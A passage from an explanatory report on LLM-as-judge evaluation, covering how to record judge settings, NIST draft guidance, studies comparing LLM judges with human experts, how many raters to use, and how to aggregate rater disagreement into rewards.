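| Exact judge model and version, with the date | A new version may have a different severity or make different mistakes |
| Full prompt and everything the judge received | In Im's study, a verifier rejected a legitimate change because its input stopped before the relevant line |
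| Rubric version, including examples and exceptions | A new example can change which borderline answers pass |
| Sampling settings and number of runs | Yagubyan's judges reversed their verdicts less often at a temperature of zero |
| Whether the judge graded criteria together or separately | Huynh and colleagues found large differences between the two |
| Aggregation rule and treatment of invalid verdicts | Dropping refusals and counting them as failures give different scores |
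| Anchors and any correction applied | Others can check the correction or undo it |

*Frozen Judges* gives an example of such a record. It names the judge models, publishes the prompts, and states that each request produced one verdict. If a program could not read a verdict, the judge tried once more, and a second unreadable verdict counted as a rejection. However, the judges used their providers' default sampling settings, which can change without notice, so recording the actual values is safer where the provider discloses them.

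A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of 8,750 patches. The researcher based the main analysis on the other three judges and reported Claude's partial results separately. Having another model judge the remaining patches would have mixed two levels of strictness under one judge's name.

When a judge has to be replaced, the developer can have the old and new judges grade the same recent answers and use the overlap to link their scales, as in the Rasch model. This has to happen before the provider withdraws the old judge. If the old judge is already gone, the developer can regrade the saved answers with the new one, which is a reason to keep the answers as well as their scores.

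### What NIST's guidance covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to write guidance on evaluating AI systems. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. AI 800-2 is voluntary, and no final version appears to have followed.

The draft covers language models and agents. It groups its practices under three tasks: defining the evaluation's objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It is meant to support valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations, and recording a judge's settings serves the same purpose. NIST's announcement sets no requirements for rubrics, anchor sets or the severity of LLM judges.

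AI 800-3, a finished report from February 2026, is about statistics. NIST's *New Report* explains that evaluators should say which of two quantities a score estimates. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is performance on the wider range of questions they represent. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain, because a different sample of questions could have given a different result. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

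The report also recommends that evaluators use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. It demonstrates one on 22 language models and three benchmarks, estimating each language model's ability and each question's difficulty, which play the same roles as quality and difficulty in the Rasch model. NIST's summary mentions no term for a judge, but the three benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so a judge's severity would have had little effect on the scores. An evaluator who grades by rubric could add a term for the judge's severity.

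NIST's later *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is also still an initial draft, which opened for comment on 24 November 2026. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results, the stages where rubric design and calibration matter most.

Rubrics have no common standard. *Autorubric* describes the techniques for grading with them as scattered across papers that use inconsistent terms, and benchmarks such as HealthBench and ResearchRubrics each have their own scales and weights. An agent that scores 60% on one and 50% on the other hasn't necessarily done better on the first, even if the same calibrated judge graded both.

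## Does closer agreement among judges mean more accurate evaluation?

Closer agreement makes an evaluation more reliable, but more accurate only if the judges agree on the right verdicts. In a trial by Han and Kim, one HealthBench criterion required that an answer not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, judges from different companies, both wrongly passed an answer that consisted entirely of questions. Haiku did so despite its own explanation that the answer asked questions and should fail.

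To find mistakes that judges share, a developer has to compare their verdicts with something else, usually people's ratings.

### Rewriting the clauses on which judges split

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, published in October 2026, Han and Kim tested whether a developer can repair a rubric by using only the disagreement between judges. Their procedure uses no human labels:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric into small clauses.
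2. Five judges (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) apply each clause to a fifth of the texts.
3. A program ranks the clauses by how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts, and selects up to five for each quality being graded, but never more than half.
4. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, after reading the texts on which the judges split and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it adds examples that all five judges passed or failed.
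5. The judges grade the remaining texts with the new rubric.

Han and Kim also made a control rubric, in which the same editor rewrote an equal number of clauses, chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected. Huynh and colleagues had found that added examples alone can change a judge's scores, so without this control, any rise in agreement could have come from editing in general.

The table shows the results for news summaries, medical conversations from HealthBench, and chatbot dialogue. Agreement between judges is measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with people is measured by a different statistic for each dataset, so it can be compared only within a row.

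| Texts | Between judges: original | Contested clauses rewritten | Other clauses rewritten | With people: original | Contested clauses rewritten | Other clauses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| Medical conversations | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Dialogue | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

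On news summaries, rewriting the contested clauses of the rubric raised agreement among the judges, measured by alpha, by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092), while rewriting other clauses hardly changed it. The gain therefore came from choosing the right clauses, which suggests that disagreement shows where a rubric is unclear. But agreement with the experts' ratings changed by only −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021).

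Neither of the other datasets met Han and Kim's preset criterion, a rise in alpha of at least 0.05 with an interval that excluded zero. On the medical conversations, agreement with physicians fell by 0.023, but the fall was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Han and Kim suggest that the editor resolved unclear clauses without knowing how the experts had read them. In the paracetamol example, the editor might decide that the daily limit counts as "the warnings the user needs". The judges would then agree more with one another but less with any physicians who expected a warning about other medicines.

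On all three datasets, agreement with people was lower after the editor rewrote the contested clauses than after it rewrote the others. This fits the explanation, but the intervals for all three differences include zero. There is also a simpler explanation for the news summaries. The main comparison used the average of the five judges' scores, which already cancels some of their differences. Individual judges could have moved closer to the experts without changing that average.

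The study does not rule out that consensus sometimes improves accuracy. The interval for news summaries includes both a small gain and a small loss, and the 320 summaries in the test came from only 20 articles. In the medical test, the editor rewrote 5 of 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the cases. The editor also belongs to the same model family as three of the judges, so its wording may have suited them. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what the clauses mean, but they did not test that combination.

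### Judges that agree with each other more than with people

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among LLM judges, among people, and between the two groups. Three people and five LLM judges graded 1,182 answers about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. They used three rubrics, but only the task quality rubric had requirements that a grader could verify. The table gives average correlations between pairs of graders.

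| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the last two rubrics, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. A developer who looked only at agreement among the judges could conclude that they were as good as people. Mukherjee and colleagues call both rubrics subjective, which is debatable for hallucinations, because a grader can often check whether an answer contains an invented fact. The judges may instead have differed from people because they lacked local knowledge.

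When the researchers compared the judges with the average of three people's scores for task quality, the correlation rose to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people. This makes the judges appear to outperform people, but only because an average contains less random error than one person's scores.

To test whether a larger panel would help, the researchers converted correlations into angles:

angle = arccos(correlation)

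The angle between two sets of scores is 0° when they rise and fall together perfectly and 90° when they are unrelated. For each answer, the researchers set one person's score aside and used the average of the other two people's scores as the standard. They then compared the score they had set aside, and the scores from panels of different sizes, with that standard.

| Rubric | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (estimate) | One person |
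|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 51.2° | 50.0° | 56.4° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 67.6° | 66.5° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 65.5° | 64.6° | 63.8° |

On task quality, even two judges were closer to the standard than one person was. On the other rubrics, five judges closed 70 to 80% of the gap but still did slightly worse than one person. The estimate for unlimited judges assumes that the benefit of each extra judge keeps shrinking at the same rate. If that holds, adding more judges of this kind would never quite close the gap, because they share some of their errors.

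These results come from one verifiable rubric, so they can't establish a general rule about verifiable and subjective criteria. The gap also varied by language. The judges' correlation with one another exceeded their correlation with people by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu.

### What clinicians in Rwanda saw

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar pattern in health care. Rwandan community health workers submitted questions about patients, and five language models and local clinicians answered them. Five LLM judges and six other clinicians graded about 3,000 of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The average rank correlation was 0.51 between two LLM judges and 0.37 between two clinicians, but only 0.24 between an LLM judge and a clinician.

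The clinicians agreed with one another slightly more than the judges did, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0.55 compared with 0.50). Alpha also reflects differences in severity, which were large. On 8 of the 11 criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient than the clinicians and GPT-5 was harsher.

Williams and colleagues counted a judge as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs with at least 95% probability. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched them on 4 of the 11 criteria. This test compares average scores, so a judge could pass it and still disagree with the clinicians about individual answers. A judge could also fail because it was consistently harsher or more lenient than the clinicians, which calibration can correct.

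Combining the judges' scores helped only when some judges had more weight than others. A panel that gave all five judges equal weight matched the clinicians on one criterion. A panel with weights fitted to the clinicians' scores matched them on five criteria, but the researchers fitted and tested the weights on the same data, so the panel may match clinicians less well on new data.

The clinicians found some demographic bias (unfair treatment based on features such as age, sex or ethnicity) in the answers, but the judges gave virtually every answer a perfect score on this criterion. Percent agreement between the judges would have been close to 100%, yet no panel of them could have matched the clinicians, because weighting the judges' scores differently can't recover a concern that none of them raised.

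The models were from 2025 and were given a simple prompt, and Williams and colleagues think Rwandan guidelines or worked examples might improve the results. The rubric matters too. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human evaluators, using a previously validated rubric for clinical summaries.

The clinicians' scores also have weaknesses. The odds of a higher rating were 2.65 times as great when another clinician had written the answer. That may be bias, or the clinicians may have valued something that the judges missed. Williams and colleagues also point out that a judge might disagree with clinicians because it is closer to the correct answer, and that medicine often has no independent definition of "correct" to check this against.

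### How good is the human standard?

Experts in law and finance also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,100 professional tasks, with rubrics written by experts in each field. Two experts and three LLM judges graded answers to 101 of the tasks, marking each criterion as met or not met.

| Grader compared with the experts | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
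|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

The experts' agreement with each other was no higher than the two leading judges' agreement with them on kappa, but slightly higher on macro F1. The differences are small and the published figures have no confidence intervals, so neither ranking is reliable.

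The experts seem to have disagreed mainly about how the criteria applied, since independent experts had accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. PRBench's criteria also followed the usual advice to state one objective requirement each, yet kappa was only 0.589.

A judge's accuracy can exceed the rate at which experts agree with each other. Suppose every criterion has a correct verdict, half the answers meet it, and two experts are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors. The experts agree on 74.5% of verdicts (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15), a kappa of 0.49. A judge that is always right agrees with each expert 85% of the time, a kappa of 0.70. Under the same assumptions, a judge that agrees with the experts as often as they agree with each other is about as accurate as one of them.

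A judge that matches the experts on most criteria could still miss every case of one serious fault, as the judges in Rwanda did with demographic bias. An overall kappa might not show this.

Human agreement also varies widely between tasks. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) lists public datasets in which kappa between people ranges from 0.09 to 0.94. Treating a few people's labels as the truth is fairly safe near the top of that range but badly misleading near the bottom.

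### How many people should rate each answer?

Many benchmarks collect three to five ratings for each answer and keep the majority verdict. Suppose 40% of people would call a particular answer unsafe. A panel of three people chosen at random will call it unsafe 35% of the time, so two such panels will give opposite verdicts in 46% of cases. With 21 people on each panel, they will still disagree in 29% of cases.

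Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between more answers and more raters. They fitted a simulation to five sets of human ratings, on subjects such as toxic comments and the safety of chatbot conversations. In the simulation, model A produces ratings with the same probabilities as people, and model B is slightly worse:

probability of a rating from B = (1 − e) × human probability + e × random noise

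The researchers varied e from 0.1 to 0.4 and checked whether a statistical test could detect that A was better. For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, and the best split of those ratings almost always had more than 10 people rating each answer.

The right number of raters per answer depends on what the developer wants to measure. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that a developer who needs only the majority verdict should generally have more answers rated. Measuring the range of opinion requires more people per answer, because the majority verdict is the same whether raters split 60–40 or 90–10.

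Those simulations treated every rating as independent, although one person usually rates many answers. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, kept track of who gave each rating. They used a measure that compares the full spread of ratings, with 30% of the worse model's ratings random. Among the numbers of people per answer they tested, the one that gave the clearest result rose from 40 to 100 for chatbot safety and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments. Fewer people might still have been enough.

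By this standard, using two experts per answer, as in PRBench and the Rwandan study, can give a rough idea of how much experts agree but can't show how opinion is distributed on any one answer.

### Error to remove, or information to keep

There are two views of what a developer should do with disagreement. The traditional view is that each answer has one correct verdict, which people and judges observe with some error, so more ratings, clearer rubrics and discussion should bring the verdicts closer to it. The Rwandan study set its human standard this way. When two clinicians' scores were more than a point apart, they discussed the case with a supervisor, much as committees do when they write clinical guidelines. Williams and colleagues did not record how the scores changed, so nobody can tell whether discussion corrected mistakes or persuaded one clinician to give way.

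The opposing view, which some language researchers call perspectivism, is that a single label can erase real differences in judgement. Pandita and colleagues summarise its argument that variation in ratings of toxicity or hate speech reflects differences in viewpoint. If a joke offends most members of a small group and nobody else, the majority label will be "not offensive", however many people rate it. Korn and Welty argue that understanding why people disagree matters as much as knowing where they agree.

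Which view is right depends on why the raters disagree. The traditional view is right when the correct verdict doesn't depend on who is judging. For example, whether an answer states the correct maximum dose of paracetamol doesn't depend on anyone's values, so a rater who gets it wrong has made a mistake. The traditional view is also right when a rater misses a line, lacks a necessary document, or would give a different verdict tomorrow.

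The case for preserving disagreement is strong when informed people still disagree after reading the same material and agreeing on what the criterion means. It is stronger if the split follows a stable difference between them. *D3code*, one of the datasets in these simulations, contains offensiveness ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries, along with their age and gender, so a researcher can look for such a pattern. A wide spread of ratings alone doesn't justify preserving disagreement, because careless rating produces one too.

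The argument for preserving disagreement also applies much less to LLM judges. If Claude passes an answer and Gemini fails it, no group of people necessarily holds either view. In the Indian study, the LLM judges' scores varied less than people's. A split between judges is a useful sign that a rubric is unclear, as Han and Kim found, but it can't replace asking people.

### What a single reward has to decide

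An evaluation report can show how much judges disagree by publishing the spread of their verdicts next to the average. But a training reward is a single number, so the developer has to choose whose disagreement counts and how much.

Suppose ten people judge whether two answers to a sensitive question are acceptable. Seven belong to one community and three to another. All seven accept answer X and all three reject it. Four of the seven and two of the three accept answer Y.

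| Reward | Answer X | Answer Y | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all ten who accept it | 0.70 | 0.60 | X |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Share who accept it in the less satisfied community | 0 | 0.57 | Y |

Every row uses the same ratings, so collecting them more accurately wouldn't settle which answer the agent should learn to prefer. The share of all ten raters favours the larger community, but it would favour the smaller one if the developer had recruited more of its members. The last rule gives three people as much influence as seven, which may be right for a question about how to address the smaller community and wrong for one about a medical fact.

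A developer could also leave contested answers out of training, but the agent will still have to answer the same kinds of questions, and will rely on whatever it learned elsewhere. Whichever option the developer picks, they should document who supplied the ratings, which rule combined them, and what happened to answers the raters disagreed on. They should also keep the individual ratings so that others can test what a different rule would have favoured.
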